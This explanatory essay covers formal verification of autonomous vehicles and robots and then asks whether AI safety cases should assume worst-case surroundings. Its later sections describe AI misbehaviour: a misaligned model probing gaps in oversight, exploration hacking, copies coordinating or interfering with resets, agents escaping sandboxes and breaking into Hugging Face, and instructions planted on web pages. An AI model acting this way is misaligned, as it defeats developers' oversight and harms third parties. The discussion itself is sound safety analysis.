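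Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller removes half of its estimated offset. If the true offset is x and the estimation error is e, the next offset is x − (x + e)/2 = (x − e)/2. This stays between −1 and 1 as long as |e| is at most 2 − |x|. The controller can therefore tolerate an error of 2 metres in the middle of the lane but only 1 metre at the edge.

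The limits in this example come entirely from the controller and the lane, so they would be the same for any network. Hsieh and colleagues worked out an early form of this approach in 2021. They fitted a simple formula to the network's typical output and made it the centre of the set. Then they calculated the largest set around that centre that keeps the vehicle safe, and used a program-analysis tool to prove the result correct for the controller's code.

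Hsieh and colleagues did not prove conformance, because a proof would have to cover every image the camera could take. They instead measured how often the real network's estimates fell inside the set, for a simulated car and a simulated robot driving between rows of corn. The match was over 90% in some conditions but poor in parts of the state space, so the safety proof doesn't cover the vehicle there.

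Makers of conventional sensors supply something like a contract when they guarantee a sensor's accuracy under rated conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses such guarantees in a simulated emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is reliable if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The system takes the median of the three measured distances. If the radar and laser readings are both within some error of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because the median always lies between those two readings.

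This proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance. Testing the whole system without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%. Both bounds have 99.8% confidence. The result depends on the manufacturers' claims being true, which they assume. It also applies only to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

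### Correcting the estimate

A controller can't check a contract directly while driving, since M(x) depends on the true state. Miao and colleagues instead compute all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest one were the true state. If the network reports a gap of 40 metres in fog and the true gap could be anything from 30 to 50, the controller behaves as if it were 30. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the network conforms to the contract.

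They tested the method in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them, including every scenario with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased the average time to finish those by only 2.8%.

Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to estimates that broke the contract. They had learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 examples, and on new data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That rate is good for a predictor but too low for the premise of a safety proof. If each estimate independently met the contract with that probability, the chance of 20 in a row doing so would be only 0.16. In practice, the violations probably come in clusters and many do no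 harm, which would explain why the method worked as often as it did.

The proof also needs an ordering of states by risk, in which any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for a gap of 30 metres is also enough for 50. It is less plausible for steering. If the car might be near either edge of its lane, a sharp right turn could keep it in the lane at the left edge but take it out at the right edge. Miao and colleagues measure risk partly by distance from the centre of the lane and chose the weights in their formula by trial, so this condition also rests on experiment.

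## Controllers, code and hardware

Other parts of a system besides perception also make choices outside the proof writer's control. A learned planner picks the action, an operating system determines which piece of code runs next, and a processor rounds the results. Engineers can replace these parts, unlike pedestrians or weather, so it matters which replacements keep a proof valid.

### Permitting a range of actions

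Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a robot that drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. At each decision the model offers two options:

- If d ≥ εV, drive at any speed from 0 to V.
- Stop.

The robot covers at most εV before its next decision, so driving never takes it past the obstacle, and stopping is always safe. If V is 0.5 m/s and ε is 0.2 s, the robot may pick any speed when it is at least 10 cm away and has to stop when it is closer. (The model lets the robot change speed instantly, which is accurate enough for a slow robot with good brakes.)

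The proof holds for every choice the robot could make within the allowed range, even though the designer controls that choice. It therefore covers a fixed speed, a battery-saving rule or a neural network, as long as each stays within that range. The car proof did the same by allowing any acceleration within set limits. Platzer's group calls a model that leaves the choice open in this way a control envelope.

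Cleaveland and colleagues' aircraft game models the protected aircraft's acceleration the opposite way, as benign. The engineer therefore has to find an acceleration that works and has no guarantee that any other will.

### The refinement laws

Refinement replaces a model with a more definite one while keeping the proof valid. Mamouras mentions the two basic moves, removing adversarial options and adding helpful ones. Adding adversarial options or removing helpful ones can invalidate the proof.

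| Change | Adversarial choice | Helpful choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove options | The proof survives | The proof may fail |
| Add options | The proof may fail | The proof survives |

The corridor robot illustrates the safe kind of removal. If a designer keeps only "drive at 0.3 m/s" and "stop", every run of the new robot was already a run of the old model, so none ends in a collision. The other kind of removal can make a claim false. In the climb-or-descend game with the intruder choosing first, the protected aircraft wins by doing the opposite. If a designer removes its "descend" option because there is a mountain below, it will collide with an intruder that climbs.

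Even some adversarial options must stay in the model. If the designer deletes "stop", a robot 5 cm from the obstacle has no permitted action in the model, so the safety claim holds vacuously even though the real robot keeps moving.

Refinement doesn't preserve a claim that the robot *can* reach the end of the corridor, either. The claim depends on the robot making helpful choices, but the permitted range includes a robot that always stops.

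These laws make it hard to build a controller from a "there exists" proof. Running code makes one choice at a time, so the engineer has to remove helpful options, which is unsafe. Mamouras points out that adding options for the angel, which is safe, is not possible in synthesis because the game fixes what each player can do. The engineer needs the winning strategy itself to know which options to keep.

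### The exception for secrecy

Removing adversarial options preserves a proof of safety but can invalidate a proof of secrecy. Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Anyone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret, because both outputs are possible for either value of the bit. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a correct implementation, because the specification allows each of its outputs, but it leaks the secret.

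A safety property is a condition on each run separately, so if every run meets it, it still holds after the engineer removes some runs. Secrecy compares runs with each other, which makes it what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. For every run with secret 0, there must be a run with secret 1 and the same output, and vice versa. Removing runs can break secrecy because a removed run may have been the only match for one that remains.

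A controller that permits a range of actions can let a planner leak information through its choice among them. The corridor robot may drive at any speed up to V, so a planner could signal a secret by driving fast for 1 and slowly for 0, and the safety proof would still hold.

A program can leak a secret bit even when both outputs are possible for either value of the secret. If it outputs the secret bit with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1, an observer who guesses that the output is the secret will be right 90% of the time. The designer has to make the choice between outputs using something unrelated to the secret, such as a fair coin, or prove secrecy again for the finished program.

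### From a proof to a strategy

An ordinary proof that a player can win does not have to show how. Hybrid games are determined, so a mathematician could prove that the protected aircraft has a winning strategy by showing that the intruder has none, without working out whether the pilot should climb.

*Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* describes logics that exclude such proofs. In a constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" must include a method for finding out which of them holds, and a proof that some number exists must include a method for computing it. Constructive differential game logic applies this rule to hybrid games, so that each part of a proof corresponds to a piece of program:

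- Where the controller chooses between two moves, the proof contains a rule for picking one from the current state, which becomes an if-statement.
- Where the controller chooses a value, the proof contains a formula for it, which becomes an assignment.
- Where the opponent chooses, the proof covers every option, so the program waits for the move and has a response to each.
- Where a game repeats, the proof contains an argument that works for every round, which becomes a loop.

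In the climb-or-descend game with the intruder moving first, the resulting program is the rule "do the opposite of the intruder".

Comparing real numbers needs more care. "The gap is at least 30 metres or it is less than 30 metres" is true but has no constructive proof, because if the gap is exactly 30 metres, a computer reading it digit by digit may never have enough digits to decide. "The gap is more than 30 metres or less than 30.1 metres" can be proved constructively, because a few digits are always enough to establish one or the other. If the gap is between 30 and 30.1 metres, the comparison may return either answer, so the strategy has to be safe with both. This makes the proof harder, but real distance sensors have the same limitation.

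In *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, Bohrer and Platzer (2020) replace the controller's choices with the winning strategy. This leaves an ordinary hybrid system in which only the opponent chooses, and they prove that it satisfies the same property as the game. Engineers can then use older tools made for hybrid systems without players, including the monitors described next.

### Monitors that compare the model with reality

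As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, a safety proof about a hybrid system applies to the physical machine only as far as the model fits it. ModelPlex, a method built into the prover KeYmaera X, checks the fit while the machine is running. From a verified model it derives a formula that compares the values before and after a step, and that is true only if the model allows the step. For the corridor robot, with v⁺ as the proposed new speed, the main part is

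(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

Bohrer and colleagues place an unverified controller inside a loop that uses two such monitors:

1. The controller proposes a speed.
2. The controller monitor checks the proposal against the formula. If it fails, the loop substitutes a fallback action, which is to stop.
3. The robot carries out the action.
4. The plant monitor checks whether the next sensor readings are consistent with the model of the robot's motion.

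If the robot is 8 cm from the obstacle and the controller proposes 0.3 m/s, the controller monitor rejects the proposal. If the measured gap shrinks from 100 cm to 80 cm in 0.2 seconds, the plant monitor signals an error. The robot can drive at most 10 cm in that time, so the obstacle is moving, somebody has pushed the robot, or the sensor is wrong, and the proof covers none of these cases.

The two alarms differ in what an engineer can still do about them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a fallback can repair a violation if the offending action has had no lasting physical effect, as when the monitor discards a command before it reaches the motors. But the plant monitor reacts to something that has already happened, so no theorem guarantees that stopping helps, though it is probably still wise if an obstacle is rushing at the robot.

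The plant monitor also needs some tolerance, because a differential equation gives one exact path from each starting point and real sensor readings always differ from it slightly. For the robot, the monitor therefore tests only whether the sensed motion is consistent with the top speed. Neither monitor can detect a wrong but plausible distance reading.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tries the approach on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The verified model describes a vehicle steering towards a target point on its planned path. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand and ran it on recordings from two simulators, so it could report violations but not prevent them. The table shows results for short segments of driving, with tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

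| Segment | Simple simulator | Physics-based simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros are encouraging, though they are partly an experimental finding. The safety theorem covers every permitted run, but it guarantees only that the vehicle stays close to an arc leading to the target and has the right speed if it arrives. Ishii proved that some sequence of commands brings the vehicle to the target, but not that Autoware picks that sequence. The other rows show that the proof applied to 84% of segments in one simulator and 77% in the other. With a tolerance of 5 cm, these figures fell to 64% and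 44%.

### Proving a neural controller safe in advance

A monitor that keeps overriding a neural network can make the system move jerkily. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead use the monitor's formula before the system runs. They search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output violates the formula. If an exhaustive search finds none, the network always stays within the permitted range, and the original proof applies to it with no time limit. The search covers only the network's inputs and outputs, because the proof of the control envelope already covers the physics.

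They tested eight networks that other researchers had trained for a vertical collision avoidance system, one for each previous advisory. The permitted range came from the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had worked out for ACAS X. Against an intruder in level flight, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, leaving aside the advisory that signals no conflict. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb and the network's next advisory is to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found counterexamples for the two networks that were safe against level flight.

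A network for steering an airship in the wind performed very well on average, but it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. The analysis proved that this made it unsafe in large parts of its input space, which ordinary testing had missed.

The method has been practical only for small networks. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, and the searches for the collision avoidance networks took from 17 minutes to 5.5 hours. The result also depends on a network verifier that is separate from the theorem prover. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, lists a trustworthy chain of evidence between two such tools as one of the central challenges.

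### Deriving the permitted range automatically

Somebody also has to supply the permitted range. *CESAR* (2023) takes a model in which the conditions for each action are left blank and fills them in. In its train example, braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only far enough from the end of the track. For illustration, suppose a train travels at 20 m/s, can speed up or brake at 1 m/s², and decides once a second. If it accelerates for a second, it covers 20.5 m and reaches 21 m/s, and then needs another 220.5 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if at least 241 m remain.

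Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, extend this to games in which the two sides take turns in complicated ways. In their models Angel is the controller. One example has an object that must stay at a position x > 0. In each round Angel either adds a fixed amount a to the speed v as often as she likes, or subtracts 1 from v and picks a new a. Demon then lets the object move for as long as he wants, so v must not be negative when it starts moving. With x > 0, the method derives these conditions:

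- Angel may subtract if v ≥ 1.
- She may choose to add if v ≥ 0 or a > 0, and she may not stop adding while v is negative.

The method then gives all of Angel's choices to Demon, who must obey the conditions, and the controller still wins. This turns a proof that some action works into a proof that every permitted action works, so the engineer no longer has to follow one particular strategy. The conditions also ensure that at least one action is always permitted.

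A language model can propose strategies too. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) includes a prompt for a simple strategy, which a later step translates into formal constraints. If a prover then checks the constraints, a mistake by the language model makes the proof fail instead of producing an unsafe controller. But the prompt lets the model assume special starting conditions, such as an equilibrium point, if it states them, so a correct proof might cover very little of the system's normal operation.

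### Rounding, scheduling and hardware faults

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, which no computer has. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) treat rounding as a small error that an adversary chooses after each of the controller's choices. Their example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall. It may choose any speed that doesn't take it past the wall before its next decision. KeYmaera X can prove this rule safe, but the slightest error in the speed makes it unsafe. A robot touching the wall has to choose a speed of exactly zero, and if its true speed is 1 mm/s, it hits the wall. Stopping a metre earlier only delays the collision by about 17 minutes at that speed, because the robot can't reverse. If it can reverse, a rule that allows for the largest possible error keeps it safe.

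The method checks two conditions. The first is that, in every state, the envelope contains some action that is safe whatever the error. The second is that every action the network picks is safe whatever the error. If the first condition fails, no network can meet the second, so the engineer should repair the envelope before blaming the network. The 2024 work on neural controllers included an envelope for adaptive cruise control that failed the first check. It let the car get so close to the one in front that only braking at exactly the maximum rate would avoid a crash. With a revised envelope, the network passed.

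Proving that a controller tolerates errors can also reduce the hardware resources it needs. One robot controller was safe with speed errors of up to 0.25, so a tool could reduce its arithmetic from 32 bits to at most 17. The controller's running time fell from 68 processor cycles to 30.

*VeriPhy* handles rounding by calculating a lower and an upper bound for every number. If the bounds are too far apart to establish that an action is permitted, the program uses the fallback. *VeriPhy* also translates the controller into machine code with a verified compiler. The engineer must still trust several other parts, including about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers and the memory separation between the unverified controller and the program that checks it.

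The operating system decides when code runs, so scheduling is another adversarial choice. An unrestricted scheduler could postpone the braking code forever, so the model has to limit the delay, as ε does for the corridor robot. Ishii set this limit to 0.03 seconds, the longest interval recorded in the simulations, although the software's settings permit up to 0.06 seconds. A busier computer might therefore exceed the limit.

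Hardware faults can undo a check after the program has made it, for example by flipping a bit in a speed command that the monitor has just approved. No program can withstand an adversary who may flip any bit at any time, so designers assume a limit on the number of faults. Three computers can calculate the same command and pass on the majority's answer, which is correct if at most one computer is faulty. If each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are faulty is about 3 in 100 million. This figure would not hold if the computers shared a power supply, because one failure could affect all three.

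### Bugs in verified software

A distributed system runs on several servers that have to stay consistent even if messages go missing or a server crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems whose code came with machine-checked proofs: four in IronFleet, eight in Verdi and four in Chapar.

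| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols for keeping the servers consistent | 0 | None |

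Many of the 11 bugs arose because the environment could do something the developers had not considered. Verdi's developers assumed one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but it may return only part. They also assumed no crash would occur between erasing an old backup and writing the new one. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of these nine was in code generated from a verified function. The code ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

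The other five bugs did not affect the running servers but weakened the guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never included handling duplicates. Either way, an application that relied on duplicates being handled would have been faulty despite the valid proof.

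The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of looking, which is good evidence for verification because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year in four comparable unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the others were large products in daily use. They also cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, which is verified.

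Their remedy is to test the assumptions around the proof. One method is to damage the program deliberately and check whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't require what the damaged part did. The same test would suit a controller. If the proof still succeeds after someone deletes the brakes from the model, it doesn't depend on braking.

Later evidence is more limited. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had verified these programs' code, so the bugs show only that a sound design does not guarantee a sound program. The cruise control envelope is a closer parallel to the 2017 study. Its proof was valid and its network passed the check, but it relied on the false assumption that a car can brake at exactly the rate its computer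 requests.

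## Whether AI safety cases should assume the worst case

Tyres limit how hard the car ahead can brake, so a designer can prove that a following car is safe against the hardest braking that is physically possible. An AI system that answers strangers' questions, writes code or spends money has far fewer such limits around it. Whoever writes its safety case still has to decide how badly the surroundings may behave. The argument for assuming the worst goes as follows:

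1. A proof gives no information about behaviour outside its model.
2. Attackers, and systems that search hard for ways to reach a goal, make rare situations common.
3. A single failure may be irreversible.
4. Good average performance is therefore not enough, and the safety case has to cover the worst that the surroundings can do.

### Behaviour outside the model

A proof covers only its model. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems occurred where the verified code interacted with the operating system or the network. Those surroundings were documented software, but an AI agent's surroundings include people, websites and other agents, and nobody can list everything they might do.

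A proof that treats uncontrolled choices as adversarial still relies on a model, and it covers only the behaviours that model allows. The premise behind assuming the worst case is therefore a reason to allow many behaviours, but it provides no way to tell whether the model allows enough of them.

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, an essay about terrorism and public policy, Schneier (2010) argues that worst-case thinking unfairly requires anyone proposing an action to prove that the nightmare scenario is impossible. He adds that it rewards ignorance because it focuses on what people don't know and what they can imagine. He is right that a gap in a model is not itself evidence of danger. Other evidence can fill the gap. Waymo's crash counts, for example, include events that nobody modelled. But such evidence is useful only if future conditions resemble those it came from, and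 an attacker can make sure they don't.

### What search does to rare events

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on one prompt in a million. Ordinary users who aren't looking for failures will cause about one in every million prompts. An attacker whose program tries prompts at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure within three million attempts. The attacker can then reuse or publish that prompt, and the safeguards will fail close to 100% of the time for anyone who uses it.

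Search can have the same effect as an adversary. Suppose a planner tests a million plans in a simulator and picks the one with the highest score, and one plan in 100,000 gets a perfect score only because of a bug. A plan chosen at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploiting the bug, but the planner will almost certainly pick one that does, because about ten of its million plans exploit the bug and they all get the top score.

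AI systems are now good at this kind of search. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judges that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes agents that got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

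The main objection to assuming the worst case is that most environments are not adversarial. The timing of rain doesn't depend on when a camera is weakest, and an operating system doesn't schedule its threads to cause a crash. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) makes the same distinction within AI training. A misaligned AI would look for any gap in its developers' checks, so closing most of the gaps would achieve little. But the training algorithm doesn't select models for being harmful. If some of the models it could find are harmful, the risk depends on how common they are. If half were harmless, the developers would have an even chance of getting a harmless one.

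Many uncontrolled choices are better modelled with a measured probability than as adversarial. However, a benign choice can become adversarial. The text on a web page is harmless to an AI agent until somebody learns that the agent reads it and plants instructions there. Frequencies measured before then no longer apply.

### Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris separates several reasons for worst-case thinking that people often confuse. They call for different answers when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched:

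| Reason | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
| --- | --- |
| Something is optimising against you | It would be a strange event by chance, but something is selecting for it |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's discuss the actual probabilities |
| You want a solution that works in general | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will also work in easier ones |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than expected | Perhaps, but this is where extra effort makes the most difference |
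| Many unlikely things all have to go right | Each one is unlikely, but it is worth preventing them all |

(He also mentions a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that people generally plan too optimistically.)

Cryptographers want a general solution, so they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening. A method that is secure under this assumption also works when there is no eavesdropper. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. That ease is a good reason to treat even a thread scheduler, which isn't trying to cause failures, as an adversary, as long as the proof still succeeds.

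Shlegeris suggests that the chance of success might follow an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The slope of such a curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This product is 0.25 when p = 50% and about 0.01 when p = 1%, so a little extra progress helps about 25 times as much when p = 50%. On this model, a researcher who thinks disaster unlikely should work on scenarios worse than the expected one, while a researcher who thinks disaster more likely than not should work on scenarios better than expected.

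Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with reducing the list to two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus on the possibility that they will? The first question is the relevant one for a safety case, which is a claim about what will happen. The logistic curve may be a good reason for a researcher to spend a year on a pessimistic scenario, but it isn't evidence that a particular system will face one.

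### Low stakes and high stakes

Irreversible failures, such as leaking a medical record, are a problem for any developer who plans to learn from mistakes. A rude answer is less of a problem because the developer can retrain the chatbot afterwards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, for example, lists learning from iterative deployment among the company's principles, but a developer can learn from a failure only if it leaves them able to correct the system.

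Many failures cause serious harm only as they accumulate over many decisions, and for these the argument for assuming the worst case is much weaker. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is high-stakes if a few decisions can cause a catastrophe.

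The formal definition uses three quantities:

- **ρ** is the most that any single output can change the expected value of the future, if an aligned AI makes every later decision.
- **k** is the number of steps before the developers can train the AI on the results of a given step.
- **T** is the total number of steps.

The goal is for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned AI's by no more than about ρk√T, where ρ is the most a single decision can lose, k is the number of decisions between retrainings, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a customer-service AI can lose at most $10 per decision and the company retrains it after every 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the permitted loss over a million decisions is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, an average of $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 10 cents. If a single decision could lose $1 billion,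 the formula would permit an average loss of $100 million per decision over the first million decisions, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Christiano argues that training can reach this goal. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from individual decisions, because ρ measures each decision as if all later ones were good. Standard results on online learning, in which a system keeps training on new data as it works, limit that sum to an amount that grows with √T. These results require a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound anyway, partly because anything that makes good solutions hard to find would hold back an aligned model too. He also assumes at first that the developers can score every decision correctly, and how to do that is the problem he wants to isolate.

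Results of this kind usually hold even if an adversary picks the inputs, so low stakes require a limit on the damage from one decision, not a friendly environment. That limit is itself a worst-case claim, because somebody has to show that no output can do more than ρ damage under any circumstances.

Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous. Suppose safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If humans can't understand what the AI is doing, things can gradually get worse without any single bad decision that someone could have blocked.

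### A safety case that tolerates errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this distinction to an AI that does research inside an AI company. The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an argument that a developer might one day make. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

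The developers train the AI through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer down into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge settles individual points. The game should reward both sides most when they are honest. The safety case then rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the model close to the best possible play.
- A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
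- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly larger limit, ε.
- Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim relies on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell which errors the judge will miss or what those errors will lead to, so they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. Their sketch, like some other safety cases, therefore treats the model itself as a possible opponent. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions and that the AI cannot take that many in one run.

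If ε is only an average over many runs, the safety case also needs a limit on errors within each run or evidence that errors don't cluster. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, with ε = 0.1% and Z = 10, so the AI makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an AI that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same average, and it sabotages one run in ten.

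Frequent retraining may make such clusters harder to produce. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the AI might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. They also assume that the data centre is secure. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why that assumption needs strong evidence, because an AI that escapes its sandbox can do far more damage with one action than the safety case allows for.

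Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to rule out "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The human judgments used in training may also contain systematic errors, which more training would not remove.

In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail because one error may be enough to cause the harm, and retraining afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to do some of the checking earlier, by having the model propose many candidate actions and applying debate to them before it carries any out. This would lower the error rate further but would not fully solve the problem.

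### The costs of caution

Schneier mainly objects that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits. His blog page *Entries Tagged "risks"* quotes an example in which caution did harm. Extra security at US airports led some travellers to drive instead of flying short distances, and one study estimated that the additional traffic caused at least 500 road deaths a year.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a cautious assistant causes one serious harm per million uses, a less cautious version causes two, and a rival product causes ten. If caution drives more than about 11% of users to the rival, total harm increases. This effect is outside the scope of a proof that covers only the assistant. Caution also slows the developer down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned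 reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

One reply is that a failed worst-case proof doesn't have to lead to a ban or a crippled product. The developer can restrict the system's access, as in the offline data centre, and let it do useful work within those limits. This is a good answer for research assistants, but it is less convincing for an assistant whose users are paying for it to read their email and book their flights. For that kind of assistant, someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, as with following distances in traffic.

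Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it society might run short of power and collapse. The same problem affects a safety case whose adversary has no stated limits. Every system fails against an adversary that can do anything, so that failure is no reason to prefer one design to another.

This objection is correct, and it changes the argument's conclusion. Assuming the worst case is meaningful only within specified limits. Even cryptographers, who make severe worst-case assumptions, set such limits. They assume that an eavesdropper can read every message but does not have the secret key or unlimited computing power. The three premises show that the limits should be wide and that averages are not enough, but the choice of limits needs separate evidence.

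A related worry is that preparing for improbable disasters takes money and attention away from likely ones. This applies to a team that builds a defence against one imagined plot, but less to an adversarial proof, which covers every behaviour in its model, likely or unlikely. Small risks also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the people who label an AI's training data, but he can think of perhaps a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had a probability of one in a thousand and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.5%. Still, widening a model to include them all takes work, and a team that can't yet handle ordinary prompt attacks should probably start with those.

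### What OpenAI assumes about a model's surroundings

According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. OpenAI published several descriptions of its approach in 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assumes different surroundings for a model as it moves towards release. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, so its surroundings are the company's own computers. When staff start to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, the company also has to protect against misuse, which means some users are adversaries.

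OpenAI's safeguards include backups in case the sandbox fails. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that training takes place without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that limit doesn't include the time before the order. If staff took ten minutes to notice a problem and give the order, the model could act for up to 635 seconds, and a safety case would have to show that nothing irreversible can happen in that time.

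OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

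*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that another team member has to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and that every senior reviewer can veto the training run. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misalignment reliably, and a job pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. There must also be a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

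That plan sensibly allows for the assumptions about the surroundings to turn out false. The restriction to *known* kinds of misalignment limits the adversary, but less firmly than tyre grip does, because it reflects what people have seen so far and nothing prevents a new model from behaving in a new way.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This is not a worst-case standard either, since it allows averages and expert judgment as well as worst-case tests. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

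*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the research on alignment safety cases for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Researchers tend to use the safety case to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in those industries use it to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Starting early lets an engineer make the worst case less severe, for example by disconnecting a data centre or limiting an agent's permissions, but someone who starts after development has to accept the environment the product was built for. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply before and during training.

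### Three questions for each choice

A safety case doesn't have to use one standard throughout. Its author can ask three questions about each uncontrolled choice.

A safety case should model an uncontrolled choice as adversarial if the people or programs making it can learn how the system behaves and change what they do, because past frequencies may then stop applying. If the source of the choice can't adapt, as with weather or most hardware faults, the safety case can use measured probabilities, provided that someone also measures how failures cluster.

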